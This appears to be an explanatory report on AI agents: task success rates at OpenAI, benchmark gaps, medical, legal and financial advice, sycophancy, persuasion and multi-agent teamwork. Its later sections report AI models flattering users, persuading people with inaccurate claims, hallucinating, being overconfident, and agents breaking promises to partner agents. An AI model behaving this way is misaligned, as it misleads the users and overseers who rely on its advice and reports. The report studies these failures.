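The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

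Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The lowest rate, 25 per cent, was for writing the software that runs finished models.

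That low figure counts against the view that agents do well wherever a program can check the result, because software is easy to test. Perhaps the software that runs OpenAI's models is too large and interconnected for an agent to keep track of enough of it at once. Or researchers may give agents only the hardest parts.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may also come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The figures overstate the models' progress if researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent, but understate it if they have started delegating more ambitious tasks as the models improved.

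Researchers value the agents highly despite these failure rates. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. In an earlier report in September, OpenAI had claimed to have an automated "research intern", while saying that people still set its research priorities. "Intern" is a reasonable word for a system that fails about two-thirds of its four-to-eight-hour tasks.

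The weakness in judgement that METR found also shows up at OpenAI. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", and those who worked on the later stages of training said that people came up with every main idea in the latest models. But researchers who worked on pretraining, the first stage, said they had developed some ideas for the newest model in conversation with Codex.

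### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that estimates based on METR's tests greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle in real work. He calculates an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task an agent completes 80 per cent of the time, of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

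His figure of 16 minutes looks about right. The logistic curve above can be fitted to OpenAI's two October figures by taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks. It then gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, because the curve is fitted to only two points and 16 minutes is far outside the range of two to eight hours. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

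The size of the gap is less certain, because the two sides measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster, but replies that the gaps are much bigger than tenfold. He is right about that, but a tenfold correction would still reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. At METR's growth rate, that is six or seven months of progress instead of eighteen or nineteen. ErnestScribbler's possible error of 2.3 times could remove most of the remaining gap or more than double it.

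The benchmark side of the comparison is also partly a projection. Naam's figures for the newest models come from a rule of thumb linking METR's horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. Five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. If the rule no longer holds for recent models, some of the gap comes from the projection rather than from METR's measurements.

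Whether the gap is widening depends on how reliable an agent has to be. The same rough fit to OpenAI's March figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes, which means it doubled about every five months between March and October. This is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same period. On these figures, agents can do much longer tasks than before if succeeding half the time is enough, but only slightly longer ones if they have to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

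So Naam is right that a horizon of many hours on a benchmark doesn't mean that an employer can hand over many hours of real work and expect it back in good order. He is on weaker ground if his charts lead readers to think that real-world progress is slow. (What either trend implies for dates is a matter for the later section on forecasts.)

### How errors add up, and how agents recover from them

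A long job gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p* and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing a job of *n* steps is *p*^*n*. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes a 50-step job about 61 per cent of the time and a 500-step job about 0.7 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent reliability, those figures rise to about 95 per cent and 61 per cent.

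Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets an agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. This is one way time horizons could grow so quickly even while scores on single-step tests barely change, for example from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

But most mistakes don't ruin a job if someone fixes them in time. Suppose the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do any damage. The chance of success becomes

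(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))^*n*

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and repairs half its mistakes completes a 50-step job about 78 per cent of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. An agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none would do equally well, so better checking can substitute for better work.

Programming agents recover well from mistakes because a failed test points to the problem, and the agent can edit the code and try again. The critic in the Remote Labor Index does something similar for design work. The Center for AI Safety added it because agents tend to overrate their own work, and found that it improved results.

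The formula doesn't show the limits on recovery. An agent that misreads the brief at the second step may check all its later work against that misreading and find no fault. A critic that runs on the same model may misread the brief in the same way. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a client's confidential figures to a competitor. Each repair also adds a step that can go wrong. So *r* is high when feedback is quick and clear, and low for the judgement-heavy tasks on which METR found agents weak.

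Neither formula fits the data very well. If every extra hour carried the same risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would fall to 21 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but the actual rate was 35 per cent. In March, the rate would have fallen from 23 per cent to 5 per cent, but the actual rate was 13 per cent. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with task length.

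Recovery could explain part of this, but so could differences between tasks. If an agent can do half the tasks in a job at almost any length and can't do the other half at all, its success rate will be about 50 per cent for both short and long tasks. OpenAI's results range from 25 to 79 per cent depending on the kind of work, which suggests a similar pattern.

If failures come from random slips, an employer can reduce them by splitting the work into shorter pieces, checking each piece, or running the agent again. These measures don't help much if the agent can't do a certain kind of task. A job usually involves several kinds of task. A financial analyst who is excellent with spreadsheets but can't tell which of a company's claims to doubt will fail at the job, however short the tasks are.

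A human employee who got 95 per cent of steps right would also fail nearly every 50-step job if nobody could correct the mistakes. Employees usually avoid this because they notice many of their own mistakes and ask for help when they are stuck. OpenAI's agents don't yet do this reliably. TechRadar reports that they still need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

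## Do AI agents give good advice, and do people rely on it wisely?

In medicine, which has the best trials, AI systems now come close to primary care doctors at identifying possible diagnoses, at least while another doctor watches. People who consult a chatbot on their own benefit far less and are poor at telling its good advice from its bad. There is less evidence on legal and financial advice, and few studies follow clients long enough to see how they fared.

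### Medical trials with a doctor watching

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's system for medical conversations, built on its Gemini models. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and asks the patient questions to narrow it. Google first tested it on actors with invented illnesses. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 such cases, each spread over several visits. Specialists rated its reasoning about treatment as no worse than the doctors'.

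*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial with real patients, which took place at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it. The clinic's own doctor then received the transcript and saw the patient as usual. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each.

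AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. The final diagnosis was in the top three in 75 per cent of cases and first in 56 per cent. Doctors who didn't know whether AMIE or the clinic had produced the diagnoses and treatment plans rated the two about equally overall, but rated the clinic's plans higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness.

This comparison is imperfect. AMIE had only text to work from, while the clinic's doctors could also examine patients they saw in person. But many of the doctors had read AMIE's transcript first. Of those who had read it and answered a survey, 57 per cent thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have scored some of its marks by agreeing with a doctor who had seen its list.

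No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats, but with so few, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be about 3 per cent. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the version published in *The Lancet* reports one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and five cases that needed clinical clarification. The trial excluded emergencies, known pregnancies, mental health complaints and people without a computer.

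Because every patient used AMIE, the trial can't show whether using it improved anyone's health. A randomised trial might, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced one with the healthcare provider Included Health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that trial as still under way.

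Results from simulated video visits are mixed. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that doctors preferred a related Google system's answers to GPT-5.4's by 63 to 30 on 98 written questions. But in 120 simulated visits, experienced doctors did better than the system, especially at spotting warning signs and conducting physical examinations. In a later pilot, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE scored 70 per cent for perception and examination by video, compared with 55 per cent for the doctors. However, software did the scoring, and the margins of error overlap. Google also took part in testing its own systems, which is another reason to wait for the randomised trial.

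### Patients on their own

The main evidence that a language model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically reach the patient comes from an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

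When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group.

People left out symptoms the model needed, and when the model mentioned a relevant condition among several others, they often failed to pick it out. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated conversations didn't predict the failures of real users. This is a reason to be cautious about AMIE's results with actors, although actors are better stand-ins for patients than language models are.

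The Oxford participants had no symptoms of their own, and the models date from 2024. A person in pain might describe it more carefully, and newer models might ask better questions. AMIE is designed to lead the conversation by asking questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that lay users value a model that asks for context, even when this delays the answer by several turns.

However, newer models don't reliably get triage right, even when there is no user who might omit details. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health on written cases, in which it recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could treat at home. It also cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason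 was to decide whether to see a doctor or other provider.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries, including India and Nigeria. It scored each answer twice, once alone and once against what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, because the same advice can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. The share of high-risk answers rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. People may have brought harder problems to newer models, so this doesn't prove that the models got worse, but it is a reason not to assume that better benchmark scores make everyday advice safer.

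Xi (2026), however, summarises a more favourable study in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*. Cotte and colleagues found that patients were less uncertain after using an AI platform to assess their own symptoms, and made more appropriate use of healthcare. A tool built for one decision may work better than a general chatbot.

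Advice can also lean consistently in one direction without being wrong in any single case. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot was very cautious about medicines but tended to encourage diagnostic tests. Six widely used models showed the same pattern when given the patients' opening messages. When they mentioned tests, they recommended them without any caution 92 to 99 per cent of the time. This could become expensive for a health system if millions of patients arrive asking for scans, whereas a single doctor who orders too many has little effect.

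### Legal and financial advice

Trained users seem to get more from AI than the Oxford participants did. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a tool that looks up legal sources) or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and made them much faster on most tasks. O1-preview deepened their analysis but introduced some invented material. Students with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

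AI tools can still give wrong answers when they look up sources. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misleadingly supported answers to 17 to 33 per cent of test questions. The tools were 2024 versions, so current rates may be lower. A lawyer can check the citations, but a tenant asking whether her landlord may keep the deposit probably won't.

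*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) studied people in the tenant's position through experiments with 288 members of the public. Participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, and about equally willing when they did. They didn't follow the advice and find out whether it worked, so the experiments measured only how attractive it was.

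In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people choose investments with the help of a language model. The model was often as good as a human adviser at finding out what an investor wanted, but it struggled when the investor's wishes conflicted with each other. When it misunderstood the investor's preferences, it could steer the investor towards unsuitable assets. Participants trusted a model with an extroverted persona more and were more satisfied with it, although its advice was worse.

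*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) found that the portfolios models recommended to private investors carried more risk than necessary, for example by concentrating on one country or on recently popular sectors. Instructions meant to correct this helped only partly. A client would have trouble noticing the extra risk, because a concentrated portfolio looks excellent while its sector is rising.

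### How much should a client follow?

How much good an adviser does depends on when the client follows the advice. Suppose a client would choose correctly with probability *h* on his own, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the client follows good advice with probability *r* and bad advice with probability *w*. His chance of ending up right is

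*ha* + (1 − *h*)*ar* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

If he can't tell good advice from bad, *r* and *w* are equal and the expression reduces to

*h* + *r*(*a* − *h*)

Suppose a client is right 70 per cent of the time and his adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. If the client follows half of the advice he disagrees with, regardless of whether it is right, he is right 75 per cent of the time. If he follows all of it, he is right 80 per cent of the time, as often as the adviser. To do better than that, he has to reject bad advice more often than good. If he could reject all the bad advice and none of the good, he would be right 94 per cent of the time.

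A client who can't judge the advice should therefore follow a more accurate adviser every time and ignore a less accurate one. Research on reliance finds that people don't consistently do either.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named one way people fail to rely on advice wisely. Participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person after similar mistakes.

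Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and revised it after receiving advice. The experiments measured how far people moved towards the advice, so someone who went from 70 to 75 kilograms after hearing 80 had moved halfway. Participants moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than from people. Professional forecasters moved less in response to the algorithm's advice, which made their estimates less accurate.

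These results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants had seen none. A client of an AI adviser usually hasn't noticed any mistakes either, because most bad advice is hard to recognize. He may therefore trust the adviser too much for months, then too little after one glaring mistake.

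People seem to trust medical advice less when they think AI helped produce it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only its supposed author. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, and they were less willing to follow it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports similar findings but notes that they rest largely on what people said they would do. People may act differently when their child has a fever at night and no doctor is available.

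Professional training doesn't prevent overreliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer. The researchers didn't tell them in advance that some answers or citations would be wrong. Seeing the model's answers made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also accepted some of its mistakes. In the formula's terms, *r* was high enough to help, but *w* was well above zero.

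Some designs reduce overreliance on AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that required people either to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, to wait for it, or to ask for it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they were given a suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed uncertainty in the first person, they agreed with it less and got more answers right.

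A standing notice that AI can make mistakes can't replace a well-placed hedge, because the notice appears beside every answer and so doesn't help the client decide which ones to doubt.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. For example, an investor who has decided to put his savings into one company asks whether the plan is sensible, and the adviser praises his conviction.

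Developers can train this into a model without intending to. In a common method, raters compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. Suppose the user has made a mistake, and one answer corrects it while the other agrees with it. Raters recognise the mistake in one case in five and then always prefer the correction. In the other four, they can't tell who is right and prefer the agreeable answer 70 per cent of the time. The agreeable answer then wins 56 per cent of all comparisons, so training pushes the model towards agreeing with users' mistakes.

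*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that all five AI assistants it tested were sycophantic. Human raters, and the models trained to predict their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

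The harm sycophancy does to advice is easiest to see in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

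Human advisers flatter clients too, for much the same commercial reason. But a flattering accountant can lose the client when the tax bill arrives, and a patient's second doctor may contradict the first. An AI adviser whose developer learns only from ratings given at the end of a conversation gets none of that correction. Ratings collected six months later, or measurable outcomes, would be a much better training signal, but they take longer and cost more to collect.

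### Persuasion without accuracy

An agent that persuades well can be a worse adviser than one that doesn't, if its persuasiveness is unrelated to whether it is right. The best test of this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The preprint, released in June 2026 and since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

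In the main experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems shifted it by a further 4.6 points.

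Coaching didn't close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of practice with a tool that let them argue against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers held it to roughly human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Participants also found the slower AI more human-like, so in this setting an agent that tries to pass as a person loses some of its persuasiveness.

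Speed and length apparently matter because they let the AI make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. These are correlations between group averages, and the experiments can't separate the effect of each extra claim from the effect of the partner seeming well informed overall.

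Participants could barely detect falsehood. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly linked as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

If true and false claims persuade equally well, persuasiveness raises *r* and *w* together, and the short form of the formula applies. A client who is right 70 per cent of the time gains from a persuasive adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time. If the adviser is right only half the time, the same client ends up right 60 per cent of the time when he follows half of the advice he disagrees with, and 52 per cent when he is persuaded to follow nine-tenths of it. He would feel well advised in both cases, and probably more so in the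 second.

AI also persuaded people to donate money. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, participants gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about an unrelated subject. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points in a follow-up after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about elections but less so about advice, because someone deciding whether to sell her shares may act the same evening. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, so a label may lower the trust people report without doing much to protect them.

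The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy. People may be harder to persuade about their own health or savings, or easier, since they go to an adviser because they don't know the answer.

### When is trust justified?

Since the feeling of trust is a poor guide, a client needs another reason to rely on an agent. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who all work at Google, propose three properties an agent should have: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour.

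Besides scoring well on average, a competent agent should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, keep its knowledge up to date, and check the reliability of its sources. Marchal and colleagues want agreed thresholds for each field before wide deployment, with experts supervising the tests. Current systems partly meet this condition. AMIE has shown competence with a restricted group of patients under supervision, but no general chatbot has shown competence in giving unsupervised medical advice. The demonstrations also go out of date quickly. Halfway through the Boston trial, Brodeur and colleagues had to switch AMIE to a smaller, faster Gemini model because responses were too slow, so the results of even the best study come from two different systems.

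Falsifiability means that others can find out when the agent is wrong. The agent should set out its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would change its conclusion, as the methods section of a scientific paper does. Present systems mostly fail this condition. Many agents now cite sources that a reader can check, but Marchal and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes down may be a plausible story composed afterwards rather than a true account of how it reached its answer.

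Falsifiability may also help clients less than expected. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that people often ignore complex explanations, or trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation. The audit trail is more likely to help a professional reviewer who has the time and training to use it.

Virtuous behaviour means being truthful, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs in response to evidence. Marchal and colleagues judge that current models' honesty is limited and brittle, and that the models tend to be overconfident. For example, Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's uncertainty shrank by a similar amount over a conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong.

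Honest uncertainty would probably help an ordinary client more than any of the other requirements, because it lets him reject bad advice without being able to judge it himself. Suppose the earlier adviser, which is right 80 per cent of the time, is sure of its answer on 60 per cent of questions and is right on 95 per cent of those. It is then right on 57.5 per cent of the rest. A client who is right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds of question can follow the adviser when it is sure and trust himself when it isn't. He will then be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than either of them alone.

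Developers who want agents to challenge assumptions and admit uncertainty have to accept that some users will be dissatisfied. Marchal and colleagues note that people may find an agent unhelpful or pedantic when it challenges their assumptions, and an adviser that often admits to being unsure will seem less impressive than one that never does. They also argue that trust in human experts rests partly on institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. A patient, for example, relies on her doctor being licensed and on someone being liable, rather than checking the doctor's reasoning herself. AI advisers don't yet have settled equivalents of these safeguards.

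## Do many agents working together achieve more than one?

Several agents finish sooner and cover more material than one when a job splits into independent parts. On most other tasks that researchers have tested, a team does no better than a single agent given the same amount of computing, and often does worse. The controlled experiments involve a few dozen agents at most, so claims about thousands of agents are based on companies' own accounts and on theory.

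### Four ways to organise agents

The simplest arrangement is to have several copies of an agent answer the same question separately, then take a vote. Suppose the question has two possible answers, each copy is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority of five copies will then be right 84 per cent of the time. If each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 32 per cent of the time, so voting makes a weak agent worse. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain (the next section covers this). Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most reports and designs.

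An orchestrator with workers suits larger jobs. The workers communicate only with the orchestrator. Among peers, no agent is in charge and all of them can exchange messages. Debate is one version of this, in which each agent reads the others' answers and revises its own.

One agent can also produce work that another agent, a critic, has to approve. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a data analysis product with more than 50 agents, in which critics can veto a plan, a piece of code or a chart and send it back. With a veto, unlike a vote, one critic that notices a mistake can stop the work even if every other agent is satisfied. They report that critics caught over 90 per cent of errors before a user saw them and added 38.6 per cent overhead. These are the vendor's own figures, and they presumably leave out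 mistakes that neither the critics nor the users noticed.

### One market report

Suppose a company that makes electric cargo bikes asks for a report on the German market. The orchestrator decides the report needs four parts: the size of the market, the competitors, the regulations and subsidies, and what customers pay. It writes each worker a brief that gives the question, the kinds of source to use, the period to cover and the form of the answer.

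The four workers then search at the same time. The worker on competitors might read sixty web pages and three annual reports and return one page of notes with links. The orchestrator receives only the notes, which saves room in its context window, but any detail the worker leaves out will be missing from the report.

When the notes come back, the orchestrator finds that the competitors' combined sales exceed the size of the whole market. One worker used calendar years, and another used financial years that end in March. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe such clashes as the typical weakness of parallel workers, since each makes small assumptions that the others can't see. The orchestrator notices this one only because the totals are impossible. If the mismatch had made the market look 8 per cent larger than it is, the orchestrator couldn't have detected it from the notes. A better brief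 would have specified the period, but the orchestrator would have had to foresee the problem to write it.

The orchestrator sends one worker back to redo its figures, writes the report and may pass it to a critic. Planning, reconciling and writing have to happen in order, no matter how many workers do the research.

### Jobs that split and jobs that don't

The most thorough comparison of these arrangements is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so a team couldn't outperform a single agent just by doing more work.

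| Kind of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (orchestrator) | 55% |
| Finding facts across many websites | 32% | 35% (peers) | 21% |
| Ordinary office software tasks | 63% | 66% (peers) | 56% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52% | 51% (orchestrator plus peer messages) | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (isolated workers) | 28% |
| Planning steps in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (orchestrator plus peer messages) | 17% |

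The financial tasks resemble the market report. To assess a merger, one worker read the regulatory news, another read the company's official filings, and a third examined the effect on operations. A single agent read the same sources in turn and ran out of budget before studying any of them in depth. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. The orchestrator split this among three agents, two of which had nothing useful to do, and spent much of its budget on messages between them.

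Averaged over all the tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results ranged from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse.

Isolated workers did worst on five of the six kinds of task. This isn't evidence against voting, because a program joined the workers' answers together, mistakes included, without anyone comparing them.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Above that rate, a team has few failures left to fix but still has to do all the work of coordinating. The rule fits most of the table, but the statistical term behind it was no longer significant in their strictest check, which accounts for all 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks. Two of those sets had only 20 tasks each. How well a job splits into parts is probably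 a better guide, since financial analysis and Minecraft planning scored almost the same on the study's measure of complexity but were at opposite extremes in how adding agents affected performance.

If the rule holds, teams will become useful for fewer of today's tasks as single agents improve. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) cites an article by the same group in *Nature Machine Intelligence* titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

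### Does the gain come from teamwork or from more computing?

A team of five agents usually does about five times as much computing as one agent. A fair test has to give the single agent the same amount of computing, for example by letting it answer several times and using its most common answer. Many demonstrations of agent teams don't do this.

*PACE* (2026) pools the results of earlier studies. In 358 comparisons with a single agent that answered once, teams of agents scored about 3 points lower on a 100-point scale. Half of those comparisons came from one study, and the gap shrinks to 1 point if every study counts equally. In 360 comparisons with a single agent that could answer repeatedly, teams scored about 5 points lower overall and scored higher in only 24 per cent of cases.

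*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. With equal numbers of calls to the model, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference well within what chance would produce. When the team was allowed two to three times as much computing, it scored exactly the same as the single agent.

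Some evidence does favour using several agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 68.7 per cent for one model that votes on its own repeated answers, 70.0 per cent for a debate among four agents, and 71.4 per cent for a mixture of five different models that build on each other's answers. The differences are small, and the largest gain came from combining different models, which are less likely to share mistakes than copies of one model. *PACE* adds that a comparison with these margins matched the amount of computing only roughly, not for each question.

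More recently, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a test of command-line work and 91.9 in a mode that uses subagents, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The subagent mode removed more than a quarter of the failures, even though the 45 per cent rule predicts that adding agents lowers the score when a single agent already does this well. But the comparison doesn't include how much more computing the subagents used. A customer may not care where the improvement comes from if the price is acceptable.

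*PACE* also reports that teams scored 7.7 points higher than single agents when each chain of reasoning was limited to about 100 tokens, but single agents did better from 500 tokens upwards. Teams seem to help when a task exceeds one agent's token limit, which is also why workers help with a market report that draws on more documents than one agent can read.

### Agents as teammates

Workers can split up a report with little conversation, but much office work requires more because two people change parts of the same thing and have to keep their changes consistent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Software then merged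 their changes and tested both features.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in adding two features about 25 per cent of the time. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often.

Letting the agents message each other made no significant difference to their success. They spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced collisions in which both edited the same lines. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly and still failed because they had never discussed which values their features should use.

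Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's work wouldn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 per cent, the agents failed to exchange necessary information, for example because one didn't answer a direct question. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would create a conflict. The partner clearly restated the plan and went ahead with it.

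The successful pairs agreed on exact line numbers, divided the work explicitly and confirmed the division. The rate of conflicting edits was 29 per cent when an agent's first message contained a plan and 52 per cent when it did not.

Larger groups did worse. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Part of the drop may be because more features have to work. If each extra agent adds one feature and nothing else changes, success would fall to 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The actual rates were well below that, so coordination probably did get harder.

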